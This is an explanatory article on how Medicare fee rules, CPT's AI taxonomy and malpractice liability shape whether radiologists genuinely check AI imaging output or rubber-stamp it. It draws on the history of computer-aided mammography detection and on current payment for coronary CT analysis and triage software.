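# How payment and liability rules affect whether humans really check AI output

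## What a sign-off is and what payment and law attach to it

Human review of AI output means that a person examines what an AI system has produced before anyone acts on it. Laws, payment rules and hospital policies often require such review, and in medicine the reviewer is usually a doctor. For example, software analyses a chest X-ray within seconds, finds no suspicious spot in the lungs and drafts two lines of text saying so. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images, opens the case, and a moment later the report goes out under the radiologist's name. The record shows the same doctor's name, time and normal result whether the radiologist searched both lungs and compared them with last year's image or read only the draft.

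In both cases the radiologist has given a sign-off, which is a named person's formal approval of an output, by signature or its electronic equivalent. Genuine review also requires that the person examine the underlying evidence (here the image, not the draft) and both can and does overrule wrong outputs. A doctor who studies every image but cannot change the software's result, or who can but leaves errors standing, has not done a genuine review. Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without an examination that could have revealed an error, whether or not there was one. A radiologist who signs fifty correct drafts unread has rubber-stamped all fifty.

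Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong output, or to miss what it failed to flag. Unlike rubber-stamping, it can affect a reader who does look at the image, because a "normal" result from the software lowers the reader's expectation of finding anything. Experimenters have measured it by deliberately showing readers wrong AI output. The difference matters for policy because money and legal risk can give a doctor a reason to open the image and search it, but may do much less to change what the doctor then sees.

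### Telling a real check from an empty one

An outsider who wants to know which kind of review is going on has roughly three things to measure, and each can mislead.

Time is the easiest sign of checking to record, since reading systems can log when a doctor opens a case and when the doctor signs it. Extremely short times show that the doctor can't have checked properly, because nobody can search a CT scan of several hundred images in three seconds. Less extreme times are much less informative. An experienced radiologist may judge a plain X-ray quickly and well, and a distracted one may leave the case open during a phone call. A doctor can also meet any minimum time by waiting.

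The overrule rate is the share of outputs that the reviewer changes. A rate near zero over thousands of cases looks bad, but how bad depends on how often the software is wrong. If the software errs on 1% of scans, a perfect reviewer overrules 1% of its outputs. A reviewer who changes 1% of outputs at random has the same overrule rate but catches only about 1% of the errors. Edits to punctuation and wording also raise the rate if the hospital counts them, though they don't make anyone safer.

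The share of the software's errors that the reviewer catches and corrects is the closest measure of what matters. Calculating it requires knowing the right answer from a biopsy, a later scan or an independent second reading, and many patients have none of these. Errors are also scarce. At an error rate of 1%, a thousand scans contain about ten wrong outputs, and a reader who catches seven of the ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 40% to about 90%. Planting known errors in the workload provides more errors to measure, though readers who suspect a test may look harder than they normally do. The most informative comparison is between how often reviewers overrule the software when it is wrong and how often they overrule it when it is right. The gap between these rates is wide when reviewers really check the output, and there is no gap when they sign everything or make changes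 at random.

### How Medicare builds a fee

Medicare, the federal insurance programme that covers mainly people aged 65 and over, pays doctors from a list of more than 10,000 services. Each has its own code, in most cases a CPT code, from the American Medical Association's list of medical services. The health research organisation KFF's *What to Know About How Medicare Pays Physicians* (2025) sets out how the fee comes about. Every service carries three numbers, called relative value units:

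- physician work, for the doctor's time, skill and effort;
- practice expense, for staff, equipment and supplies;
- malpractice, for the cost of liability insurance.

Medicare adjusts each number for local costs, adds the three together and multiplies the sum by a dollar amount called the conversion factor:

fee = (adjusted work + adjusted practice expense + adjusted malpractice) × conversion factor

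The conversion factor for most doctors will fall from $33.40 in 2026 to $32.63 in 2027 (Blake, *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors*, 2026). Most of that 2.31% fall comes from the end of a one-year increase Congress granted (KFF, *Medicare Physician Payments*, 2026). Private insurers may also use the Medicare schedule's ratios to set their own fees (Committee for Responsible Federal Budget, *Fixing Medicare Physician Payments*).

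In an invented example, a reading carries 0.20 units for work, 0.08 for practice expense and 0.02 for malpractice, with no local adjustment. At the 2027 conversion factor, the fee is 0.30 × $32.63, or $9.79. A radiologist who spends three minutes on each reading brings in about $196 an hour, while one who spends a minute brings in about $587. The fee, including the malpractice part, does not depend on how carefully they read or how many errors they catch.

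The reason is that Medicare bases payment on the resources a service *typically* takes, according to the *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme. A committee of doctors convened by the American Medical Association recommends how many units each service is worth, relying partly on surveys of the specialists who perform it. CMS has accepted 90% of the recommendations on average since 1993, according to an association figure cited by KFF. Because the fee assumes a typical time, doctors earn more per hour if they work faster and less if they work more slowly. A doctor who takes an additional look is not paid for the extra time. However, paying by the minute would reward slowness, and Medicare has no good way to verify minutes spent in front of a screen. In a November 2026 CMS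 press release, the agency's administrator, Mehmet Oz, complained in general terms that fee-for-service payment "has rewarded volume over value".

CMS has begun to reclaim some of the gains from faster work. For 2026 it cut the work units of most services that it does not pay by time, including diagnostic imaging, by 2.5%. The American College of Radiology, the radiologists' professional body, says this "efficiency adjustment" is premised on rising productivity from better workflow and technology. The cut lowers the payment for the invented reading above by 16 cents, which is too little to change anyone's habits in a single year. But if AI shortens readings and CMS lowers the fee to match, a doctor who still takes the old amount of time earns less for each reading.

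### What "interpretation and report" requires

For many tests, Medicare pays separately for a technical component, which covers taking the image, and a professional component, which covers the doctor's reading of the test and written findings. The billing term for the professional component is "interpretation and report." Under the federal regulation in the eCFR's *Conditions for payment*, Medicare pays for the interpretation of radiology services to hospital patients only if the doctor has prepared a written report for the patient's hospital record.

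Medicare's rules for emergency rooms draw the clearest line between a paid reading and a glance. In CMS's *Medicare Claims Processing Manual* (2025), an "interpretation and report" of an X-ray or a heart tracing is a complete written report like one a specialist in the field would prepare. It should cover the findings, the relevant clinical issues and, where available, earlier results for comparison. A chart note of "fx-tibia", meaning a broken shinbone, is only a "review". Medicare doesn't pay separately for a review because the emergency visit fee already includes it.

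In June 2001 CIGNA, then a Medicare contractor for Idaho, North Carolina and Tennessee, applied the same distinction to a machine's output. It told doctors in a bulletin that writing "agree" or their initials on a computerized result would count only as a review. A post on the forum of AAPC, an association of medical coders, preserves the bulletin. The bulletin is old and applied only locally, but it shows that a payer refused a separate fee for a bare sign-off on a computer's finding well before the current generation of AI.

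Under such rules, an auditor can check whether a report exists and what it covers, but not what the doctor looked at. The HHS Office of Inspector General, the health department's watchdog, found that in 2008 about 71% of emergency X-ray reports and 69% of CT and MRI reports departed from at least one documentation practice that the American College of Radiology suggested. But a report's completeness does not prove how carefully the doctor read the image. A doctor who wrote a report from scratch at least had to form some view of the image, whereas when software writes the draft, a complete report can exist before any doctor has looked. Medicare requires somewhat more for readings by trainees in teaching hospitals. Under the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Teaching setting requirements for the interpretation of diagnostic radiology*, the record must document the extent of the senior doctor's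 participation.

The manual also affects whether a second reading is paid for. Medicare generally pays for one interpretation of an emergency X-ray. If the emergency doctor reads the image, writes a full report and bills first, and a radiologist then reads it and agrees, CMS treats the radiologist's reading as quality control for the hospital and denies the claim. If the radiologist agrees that there is no pneumonia but also finds a possible tumour, Medicare pays both doctors. So a second reader is paid for reporting an important difference but usually earns nothing for confirming the first reading, however long that took. A hospital that wants routine second readings has to pay for them itself.

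Medicare can pay more for a service when it is billed under a physician's name. When practitioners who are not physicians, such as nurse practitioners, bill for themselves, Medicare pays 85% of the full fee. When they perform a service "incident to" a physician's service and the claim goes out under the physician's number, Medicare pays 100%, as though the physician had done the work, according to MedPAC (2022), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. The rules for such billing require the physician to supervise the work but not to repeat it.

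### The three classes of software in CPT Appendix S

Before a payer can decide what a doctor's review of AI output is worth, it must describe what the software did. Appendix S of the CPT list provides the common vocabulary for this. Only one CPT code for an AI service existed when the appendix came before the American Medical Association's CPT Editorial Panel in 2021. The panel has since accepted 43, including some that take effect as late as 2028, according to the association's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. In May 2026 the panel approved a revision of the appendix that takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the association's *How CPT® codes pave the path for AI in clinical practice*.

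The American Medical Association's revised *CPT Appendix S* sorts software by what it outputs and how that output is used in care. Assistive software provides clinically relevant data but does not draw conclusions or derive a parameter, such as an index, score or classification. Augmentative software derives a parameter that differs in kind from the input and contributes to managing the patient, but it offers no independent interpretation. Autonomous software derives parameters and generates clinically meaningful interpretations with no doctor involved at the time.

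Autonomous software has three levels, which differ in what happens if the doctor does nothing. At Level I the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and the recommendation has no effect until a doctor accepts it. At Level II the software initiates an action but must first allow a reasonable opportunity to stop it, for example through an alert. At Level III the software starts treatment automatically and continues unless a doctor intervenes. A doctor who accepts a Level I recommendation without checking it must therefore at least click, while a doctor who never looks at Level II or III output in effect approves all of it without signing anything.

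The American Medical Association's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, the appendix before the revision, used the same three classes. The revision changes the doctor's part in them as follows.

| Class | Doctor's part in the CPT 2025 text | Doctor's part in the text for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Must interpret and report | Must interpret and report |
| Augmentative | Must interpret and report | May or may not have to work with the software; existing codes typically capture the doctor's work |
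| Autonomous, Level I | Must act before anything happens; can contest | Must use judgment to implement or reject |
| Autonomous, Level II | Gets an alert or a chance to override; may have to act | Must have a reasonable opportunity to stop the action in advance |
| Autonomous, Level III | Must take the initiative to contest | Must oversee and review performance; can intervene |

The augmentative row matters most for the question of review. The old text required an interpretation and report for all augmentative software, and its example was software that estimates blood flow through the heart's arteries. The new text drops that requirement and gives examples of where the doctor's work belongs instead. The output might be one data element in an office visit, a factor in planning an operation, or part of a separate service with its own interpretation. The American Medical Association explained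 that doctors had wanted guidance on when they must interpret and report and when software output could stand on its own.

There is a sound argument for the change. If a radiologist already receives a fee for reading the heart scan, a further fee for reading the number that software computed from the same scan could pay twice for one act of judgment. But the doctor may no longer receive a separate fee or write a separate report for examining the number. When the output becomes a data element in an office visit, the visit fee covers examining it, just as it covers the emergency doctor's "review", and the fee is the same whether the doctor questions the number or copies it into the chart. It is not yet known how much this will weaken review in practice. The word "typically" allows exceptions, and the appendix guides people who apply for new codes. It does not set fees, and the association warns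 that a code does not guarantee payment.

The boundary between the classes may also be hard to maintain, although the panel revised the text partly to sharpen it. Assistive output may use phrases such as "risk for" a disease, while a risk *score* makes software augmentative. A developer could move a product from assistive to augmentative by replacing a phrase with a number, which would remove the express requirement for a doctor's interpretation and report.

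### Negligence and the licence

Payment gives a doctor a reason to finish a reading, and liability is supposed to give a reason to do it carefully. A patient who sues for malpractice in the United States generally has to prove the four elements of negligence. The first is that the doctor owed the patient a duty of care, which a radiologist takes on by reading the patient's scan. The second is that the doctor breached that duty by falling below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably careful professional would have done. The third is that the breach caused an injury, and the fourth is that the injury led to damage that a court can compensate. A missed tumour is not enough to prove all four, because careful radiologists also miss some tumours, and if the disease was already incurable on the day of the scan, the miss may have changed nothing. A radiologist who signs a wrong draft unread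 may well have breached the standard of care, but if the draft happens to be right, there is no injury and no claim. Negligence law therefore penalises signing drafts unread only when an error injures a patient, the patient finds out, and a lawyer thinks the case is worth bringing.

Each US state licenses its own doctors to diagnose, treat and prescribe, and forbids unlicensed people to do so. Doctors also need the licence to hold hospital posts, contract with insurers and bill Medicare. Software generally holds no licence, which is one reason a licensed person so often has to sign its output. A state medical board can reprimand a doctor, attach conditions to the licence, suspend it or revoke it. The board can act when no patient has been injured, because a pattern of signing without looking can be misconduct even if every output was correct. Losing a licence ends a career, and no insurance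 policy replaces it. The threat is much larger than that of a single lawsuit, but it is also remote, because boards rely heavily on complaints and a signature on an unread report looks like any other.

### What an extra minute is worth to the reviewer

A simple calculation brings the fee and the lawsuit together. It is an illustration with assumed numbers, not an estimate. Looking only at money, an extra minute on a scan pays for the reviewer if

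(AI error rate) × (added chance of catching the error) × (chance that a miss leads to a paid claim) × (cost to the reviewer) > value of the minute

Suppose the software errs on 1% of scans, the extra minute raises the reviewer's chance of catching an error by 30 percentage points, 1% of misses lead to a paid claim, and a paid claim costs the reviewer $300,000. The extra minute then saves the reviewer an expected $9 (0.01 × 0.30 × 0.01 × $300,000). In the invented fee example, a radiologist who spends three minutes on a reading earns about $3.26 a minute, so the extra minute is financially worthwhile. If the software improves until it errs on 0.1% of scans, the expected saving falls to $0.90, which is less than the radiologist earns in a minute. The break-even error rate is about 0.36%, or one scan in 276. Better software thus weakens the reviewer's financial reason to check it, even if every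 remaining error is as dangerous as before.

Insurance lowers the benefit further, because doctors usually carry malpractice cover and the insurer pays most of a settlement. If the reviewer bears a tenth of the cost, through higher premiums and working days lost to the lawsuit, their cost falls from $300,000 to $30,000. The extra minute is then worth 90 cents at the higher error rate and 9 cents at the lower one, which is less than it costs in either case.

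A miss harms the patient whether or not anyone sues. If the average miss does $20,000 of harm, the same minute of checking saves patients $60 on average at the 1% error rate and $6 at the 0.1% rate, more than the minute costs in both cases. Doctors who considered only their own finances would therefore skip a check that was worth making. Medicare's flat fee does nothing to narrow this gap between the doctor's financial interest and the patient's benefit.

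The formula omits much of what motivates doctors besides money. Conscience is probably the largest omission, since most radiologists would be appalled to learn that they had signed a report that missed a visible tumour. Reputation among colleagues, the distress of being sued and the small chance of a board complaint also add to the value of an extra minute of checking. Other factors reduce that value. An extra look sometimes leads a doctor to overrule a correct output, which can send a healthy patient for a biopsy, and an employer's quota of readings per shift may leave no time for one. The chance of a paid claim can also change, because a record showing that the doctor dismissed something the software flagged may make a miss easier to prove. Finally, reviewers rarely know the first number in the formula, the software's error rate on the hospital's own patients, and without it nobody can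 tell whether the next minute is worth $9 or 90 cents.

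## Mammography software that Medicare paid for by the use, 1998 to 2018

Long before the current generation of AI, Medicare was paying for software that helps radiologists read images. Computer-aided detection (CAD) searches a medical image for suspicious areas and marks them for the radiologist. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first CAD system for mammograms, or breast X-rays, in 1998. By 2001 radiologists were using CAD on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms, the routine images of women without symptoms. Medicare then began paying extra for each use, and by 2008 the share in the Medicare population was 74%, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). Researchers also measured how accurately radiologists read hundreds of thousands of mammograms with and without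 CAD, so there is evidence on both how widely it spread and whether it improved accuracy.

### How CAD marks an image

A CAD program scans a mammogram for masses and microcalcifications (tiny calcium deposits that can be an early sign of cancer) and marks each suspicious spot. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* describes its intended role as a "second pair of eyes" in place of a second radiologist. The programs of this period relied on image features that engineers had designed by hand. *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning* explains that neural networks that learn their own features have significantly outperformed such methods in image recognition since 2012. The accuracy figures for these older CAD programs therefore can't be applied to current AI.

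The FDA requires radiologists to interpret the mammogram before they see the software's marks, according to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of the technology. The radiologist then displays the marks, looks again at each marked spot and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Because CAD misses some cancers, the radiologist must not drop a suspicious finding merely because the software left it unmarked. If radiologists follow these rules, CAD can only add to the findings from the unaided reading.

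Nearly all of CAD's marks are false alarms. In one study that the review describes, radiologists rejected 97.4% of them. Lehman and colleagues estimated that even if CAD raised the share of cancers found by 20%, the most optimistic view, it would reveal about one more cancer per 1,000 women, and the radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it. A high overrule rate therefore doesn't show that radiologists reviewed the marks carefully. A radiologist who dismissed every mark without looking would be right more than 99% of the time but would miss every cancer that CAD could have added.

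### How Congress set the payment

Medicare began paying extra for mammography software in 2001, a year earlier than most accounts say, under a law Congress passed in December 2000. The bill text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Medicare, Medicaid, and SCHIP Benefits Improvement and Protection Act of 2000* (2000), has a section on "new technologies" in mammography that set two temporary rates for April to December 2001. If a practice converted a film mammogram to a digital image and analysed it with software, Medicare's payment limit rose by $15. If the machine took a digital image directly and software then analysed it, Medicare paid 150% of the fee for a diagnostic mammogram of both breasts.

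The Health Care Financing Administration, which then ran Medicare, put the law into effect with *Payment Revisions For Diagnostic and Screening Mammograms Performed With New Technologies* (2001). The limit for an ordinary screening mammogram was $69.23, so the $15 addition raised it by 22%. Some practices received less than the full $15 because Medicare paid no more than the practice's own charge or the local fee for a diagnostic mammogram.

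The head of Fischer Imaging, which was developing a digital mammography system, said that Fischer and GE Medical Systems backed the proposed law, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Digital mammography payments bill splits vendors and ACR*. GE declined to confirm this. The Susan G. Komen foundation, a patient advocacy group, also supported higher payment. The American College of Radiology, the radiologists' professional body, objected to tying payment to a technology that independent research had not shown to be better, and called the measure a "last-minute special interest provision". Only one company then had an approved CAD system for breast imaging, according to *Higher digital reimbursements are no help for standard mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

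Practices might have welcomed the money anyway. According to the same report, a preliminary study of seven large institutions had found that Medicare's mammography fee would need to triple for them to break even. Congress left the fee for a standard mammogram unchanged, so new technology was one of the few ways for a practice to earn more per patient.

From 2002, CAD had its own CPT code, which practices billed in addition to the mammogram. The code's description covered the computer analysis and "further physician review for interpretation". In 2003 the fee was $19.13, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003). The technical component, for running the software, was $15.82, and the professional component, for the doctor's review, was $3.31. With two to four marks on a typical mammogram, the doctor's component worked out to about 80 cents to $1.70 a mark. Like Medicare's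 other fees, the fee did not depend on how carefully the doctor looked.

The whole fee mattered more to a practice than the doctor's part did. A practice that billed for 10,000 Medicare mammograms with CAD in 2003 would have received about $191,000 extra, before the cost of the system. By 2015 the Medicare fee had fallen to roughly $7, though many private insurers paid more than $20. Lehman and colleagues estimated that CAD cost the country over $400 million a year.

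### Accuracy in ordinary practice

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom radiologists correctly flag when reading mammograms, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they correctly clear. A useful aid should raise one without lowering the other much.

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues published the first large study of CAD in ordinary practice in 2007, which the National Institutes of Health summarises in *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007). The team gathered 429,345 screening mammograms taken from 222,135 women between 1998 and 2002 at 43 facilities in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington State. They used cancer registries to identify which women were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. Seven facilities introduced CAD during the study, so the researchers could compare those facilities'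 readings before and after the change, and also compare them with readings at the 36 facilities that never had it.

Lehman and colleagues later studied a larger and more recent set of 625,625 digital mammograms, which 271 radiologists at 66 facilities read between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists used CAD for 495,818 of them. The researchers adjusted for differences such as the woman's age and the time since her last mammogram. They also repeated the analysis without each radiologist's first year of CAD use, to allow for time spent learning the software, and the results did not change.

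The table compares the main results. The columns for 1998–2002 cover only the seven facilities that introduced CAD.

| Measure | 1998–2002, before CAD | 1998–2002, with CAD | 2003–2009, without CAD | 2003–2009, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 84,900 | 31,186 | 129,807 | 495,818 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Women recalled for more tests | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
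| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In the earlier study, CAD clearly increased false alarms. Recalls rose by nearly a third and biopsies by 20%, while the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed. Sensitivity rose by 3.6 percentage points, but this could easily be chance, because only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer and the increase amounts to five or six of them. Fenton's team estimated that for each additional cancer found with CAD, more than 150 women would be recalled and about 15 would have a biopsy.

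A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 1998 to 2006, summarised by NEJM Clinician, found a much smaller increase in false alarms. At facilities that introduced CAD, specificity fell only from 91.9% to 91.4%, and sensitivity did not change. Lehman and colleagues later found no measurable difference in specificity. Radiologists may have learned to ignore false marks, or the software may have improved, but these studies don't show which.

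The difference in sensitivity in the later study, 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, could also have been due to chance. The overall results therefore show no benefit from CAD, but they do not prove that it caused radiologists to miss cancers. Radiologists using CAD did find more ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts), at 1.2 cases per 1,000 mammograms compared with 0.9 without it. These cells don't always develop into a dangerous cancer, so the value of finding more of them is uncertain.

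The most worrying result comes from the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without. They detected 83.3% of cancers with the software and 89.6% without it. After adjustment, the odds of detecting a cancer with CAD were about half the odds without it (odds ratio 0.53). The 95% confidence interval, 0.29 to 0.97, narrowly excluded 1, the value that would mean no difference.

Lehman and colleagues urged caution about this subgroup result, which rests on small numbers. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. At the study's overall cancer rate, those would include about 230 cancers, of which the radiologists would have missed roughly 24. A few more misses would have made the difference much less striking.

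Some studies have favoured CAD. In 2008 a group led by the radiologist Matthew Gromet found that it raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. A British trial of 31,057 randomly assigned women, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), found that one reader with CAD performed similarly to two readers without it. This is good evidence that CAD can replace a second reader in an organised programme, but it doesn't show that adding CAD improved American practice, where a single radiologist usually read the mammogram.

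### What the results suggest about attention

The two American studies recorded whether a facility or a radiologist used CAD, what the radiologist concluded and whether the woman had cancer. They did not record whether the radiologist searched the image before displaying the marks, how long the search took, or which marks the radiologist considered. The studies are therefore direct evidence about accuracy but only indirect evidence about how radiologists reviewed the images.

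Automation bias could explain the lower sensitivity of the 107 radiologists, if they searched the unmarked areas less thoroughly. But there are other explanations. The radiologists may have used CAD more often on difficult mammograms, and because they typically worked at some sites with CAD and others without it, the patients or working conditions may have differed too. Thousands of false marks might also tire a radiologist who carefully examines every one.

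Lehman and colleagues cite a reader study that bears more directly on attention. When CAD did not mark a visible lesion that had no calcium deposits, radiologists were less likely to judge it abnormal. But they also cite a larger, more recent reader study that used digital mammograms, in which the marks had no overall influence on the radiologists.

The design of the early favourable studies may explain part of the disagreement. In several of them, radiologists recorded a result without CAD and then immediately recorded another with it. This made them follow the order that the FDA requires, and they could not drop a finding from the first reading without openly contradicting their own record. One such study, of 12,860 women, found that CAD increased the number of cancers detected by 19.5%. In ordinary practice, a radiologist could display the marks straight away without this showing in the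 final report. If many did so, CAD would help in the studies and fail in practice, which is roughly the pattern in the results. This is still a hypothesis, because the radiologists in the favourable studies also differed from the others in ways unrelated to reading order.

Medicare's fee did not help enforce the order. When a practice filed a claim for CAD, it reported that it had run the software, and it could collect the fee without keeping a record of the unaided reading.

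### The end of the separate fee

In 2015 Fenton argued in an editorial that Medicare should stop covering CAD, as Imaging Technology News (2015) reported. The separate payment ended on January 1, 2017, when new mammography codes that included the software replaced the two CAD codes, according to a notice from the insurer EmblemHealth (2016). The same annual revision bundled other radiology services, as AuntMinnie's *How will 2017 coding changes affect radiology?* describes, so the change may have owed more to routine tidying of codes than to the evidence on accuracy.

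Medicare made the change in two steps because its claims system could not yet process the new CPT codes, which cover a mammogram "including CAD when performed", according to RACmonitor's *Radiology question for the week of January 23, 2017* (2017). For 2017, Medicare kept its own existing codes and changed their descriptions to match. It adopted the new CPT codes on January 1, 2018. Under either set of codes, a practice received the same combined fee whether or not it used CAD, so it no longer had a financial reason to run the software on each additional mammogram.

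By 2016, just before the change, more than 92% of American facilities offering digital mammography had CAD, according to *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* The 2022 article still describes CAD as in use for most screening mammograms, but it cites a 2015 paper by Lehman and colleagues for this, so it does not measure use after 2017. Continued use would be hard to interpret anyway, because a practice that has already bought the software and built it into its routine saves little by switching it off.

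### Did payment drive adoption?

The timing is the best evidence that the payment drove adoption. Three years after the FDA approved CAD, when Medicare had only just begun paying for it, radiologists used it on fewer than one in twenty screening mammograms. Seven years later they used it on about three in four in the Medicare population. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* attributes this increase to the financial incentive. Practices were losing money on mammography, and the new fee paid them more for an examination they already performed.

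But in the same years, several early studies reported that CAD found more cancers, which gave radiologists who believed them a good medical reason to want it. A second human reader was too expensive for most practices, as Gromet pointed out, and skilled readers were scarce. About a tenth of mammography facilities had CAD within three years of its approval, which suggests that some facilities would have bought it with little or no help from Medicare.

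The move from film to digital mammography made CAD easier to use, because staff no longer had to scan each film. In the registries that Lehman and colleagues used, the share of screening mammograms that were both digital and read with CAD rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012, but part of that increase came from the replacement of film. The effect of payment on CAD use is also difficult to separate from the effect of digital equipment, because the law of 2000 rewarded both CAD and digital mammography.

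Fear of lawsuits is a weaker explanation for the timing. A radiologist might worry that a patient's lawyer would ask why the practice lacked an approved cancer-detection tool. That worry could have arisen as soon as the FDA approved CAD in 1998, yet few practices adopted CAD before Medicare began paying for it. The worry may have grown as CAD became common and practices without it began to look unusual.

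Payment was probably the main reason that CAD spread so quickly, but measuring its share would require comparing similar practices with and without the extra fee, which the national figures don't allow. The size of the fee seems to have mattered less once practices owned the software. Use continued to rise even as Medicare's payment fell by more than half between 2003 and 2015, and after Fenton's unfavourable results appeared in 2007. Medicare paid for running CAD whether or not it found more cancers, so practices lost no money when the studies found no benefit.

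## Medicare payment for AI imaging software since 2018

Medicare paid for CAD per mammogram, whether or not the software helped. It has no single method of paying for the imaging AI that followed. The amount and the recipient depend on where the patient is treated and what the software produces. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) reports that MedScout, which sells market data to makers of medical technology, found that payment determines which imaging AI tools become widely used. MedScout's business gives it some interest in stressing payment, but the history of CAD suggests the same.

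The table compares three kinds of product for patients in traditional Medicare.

| | Coronary CT analysis | CT triage | Detection aids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the payment for the software | The hospital, for outpatients | The hospital, for some inpatients | Nobody |
| Is a doctor's reading a condition? | Yes, the billing code includes it | Not for the add-on, but a radiologist reads the scan for the usual fee | Yes for the usual scan fee, but not for examining the software's marks |
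| Extra payment for disagreeing with the software | None | None | None |

### Coronary CT analysis

A coronary CT scan shows the arteries that supply the heart. HeartFlow, a Californian company, sells software that builds a three-dimensional model of those arteries from the scan and estimates fractional flow reserve, the blood pressure beyond a narrowing divided by the pressure in front of it. A value of 0.80 or less generally suggests that the narrowing is serious enough to consider a stent or bypass. Other programs measure plaque, the fatty and calcified deposits in the artery walls.

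Medicare began paying hospitals separately for HeartFlow's analysis in 2018, at $1,450.50 per patient. It lowered the rate to $950.50 in 2020, after hospitals' claims indicated lower costs. Plaque analysis received a permanent CPT code, 75577, in 2026, and the American College of Cardiology's *Highlights From the 2026 Hospital OPPS Final Rule* (2025) lists its base payment as $950.50. The doctor who interprets the result bills Medicare separately, for a few tens of dollars. Nearly all the money goes to the hospital, which pays the software company.

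The codes for both analyses include an interpretation and report by a doctor or other qualified professional. The revised Appendix S no longer requires this of all augmentative software, but it doesn't change existing codes, so the requirement still applies to these analyses until the CPT panel rewords their codes. It is stricter than the conditions CMS sets for most imaging AI.

As with other readings, though, the condition does not cover the quality of the check. Suppose the software calculates a value of 0.76 for an artery, but the cardiologist opens the scan, sees that the patient's movement blurred the image at that spot, and reports that the number is unreliable. Medicare pays the cardiologist the same fee as it would for a report that repeats 0.76, even though this report took several minutes longer. It also pays the hospital the same amount for the software.

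A low value often leads to a catheter examination and sometimes a stent, and Medicare pays the hospital for both. A cardiologist who rejects a falsely low value spares the patient a procedure but costs the hospital revenue, while rejecting a falsely normal value may bring revenue in. Fee-for-service payment thus gives the hospital more reason to welcome the second kind of disagreement with the software, though it pays for neither kind directly.

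### Stroke and CT triage

Triage software analyses a scan before any doctor opens it. If it detects signs of an emergency, it sends an alert or moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's list. Viz.ai's stroke software, for example, looks for a clot blocking a large artery in the brain and alerts a stroke specialist by phone. The radiologist still has to read every scan, flagged or not, so officially the software changes only the order of the work.

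Medicare normally pays a hospital one fixed amount for an inpatient stay, according to the patient's diagnosis and treatment. A hospital that buys new technology gets nothing extra for using it. To soften this, Medicare grants some technologies a new technology add-on payment for two to three years, calculated for each case:

add-on = 65% × the smaller of (cost of the technology) and (cost of the case − fixed payment)

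In October 2020, Viz.ai's software became the first AI product to receive a Medicare add-on payment, worth up to $1,040 a case. That add-on has since expired. Imaging Technology News' *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model* (2026) reports that CMS approved an add-on for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, for a product of the Israeli company Aidoc that flags a broad set of acute findings on body CT scans. The *FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary* lists the product as BriefCase-Triage and the maximum payment as $137.53 a case. That is 65% of the average cost, so the technology costs a hospital about $212 a case.

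A hospital may receive less than the maximum add-on, or nothing. If the stay costs the hospital $100 more than the fixed payment, the add-on is $65, and if it costs less than the fixed payment, there is no add-on. The hospital also receives no add-on for a patient it scans in the emergency room and sends home, or for a patient in a private Medicare Advantage plan, whose insurer sets its own terms. Because the hospital cannot be sure when it runs the software that Medicare will pay for it, the add-on gives it less incentive than the old CAD fee did to run the software on one more patient.

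The payment can still be an incentive to buy the software, even though the hospital loses at least $74 on each case at the average cost. A hospital with a flat annual subscription pays nothing more for an additional scan, so each eligible case brings in money that helps cover the subscription. The cost per case also falls as the hospital uses the software more, so any "average cost" is partly a guess about volume.

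A hospital claims the add-on by putting a procedure code on the bill. The code records that the hospital used the software, but not what the radiologist did after the alert. Medicare pays the radiologist separately under the physician fee schedule, and the amount is the same whether the software flagged the scan correctly, flagged it wrongly or did not flag it.

An emergency that triage software misses is more dangerous than a false alert and harder to correct, because a false alert at least brings a doctor to the scan. The missed scan stays in the normal queue, and when the radiologist opens it, they may take the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing urgent is there. Human review adds the most to triage software when radiologists search unflagged scans carefully, but Medicare pays nothing extra for that work.

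CMS is also ending an easier route to the add-on, according to the California Hospital Association (2026). Until now, technologies with a special FDA status had to show only that they were costly, because CMS accepted the status in place of evidence of newness and substantial clinical improvement. Developers will now have to show that patients do better, which depends partly on whether doctors respond well to the software. This could improve the evidence behind the products Medicare supports, but it doesn't change the reviewing doctor's incentives.

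### Detection aids

Software that marks possible lung nodules on a chest CT resembles CAD more closely than either product above does, and Medicare does not pay for it separately. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Why CMS Won't Pay for AI Lung Nodule Detection on CT* (2026), the radiologist Lauren Nicola names possible duplication of existing CPT codes as a key reason. Medicare already pays a radiologist to read the chest CT, which includes looking for nodules, so with a separate fee for the software it would pay twice for the same task.

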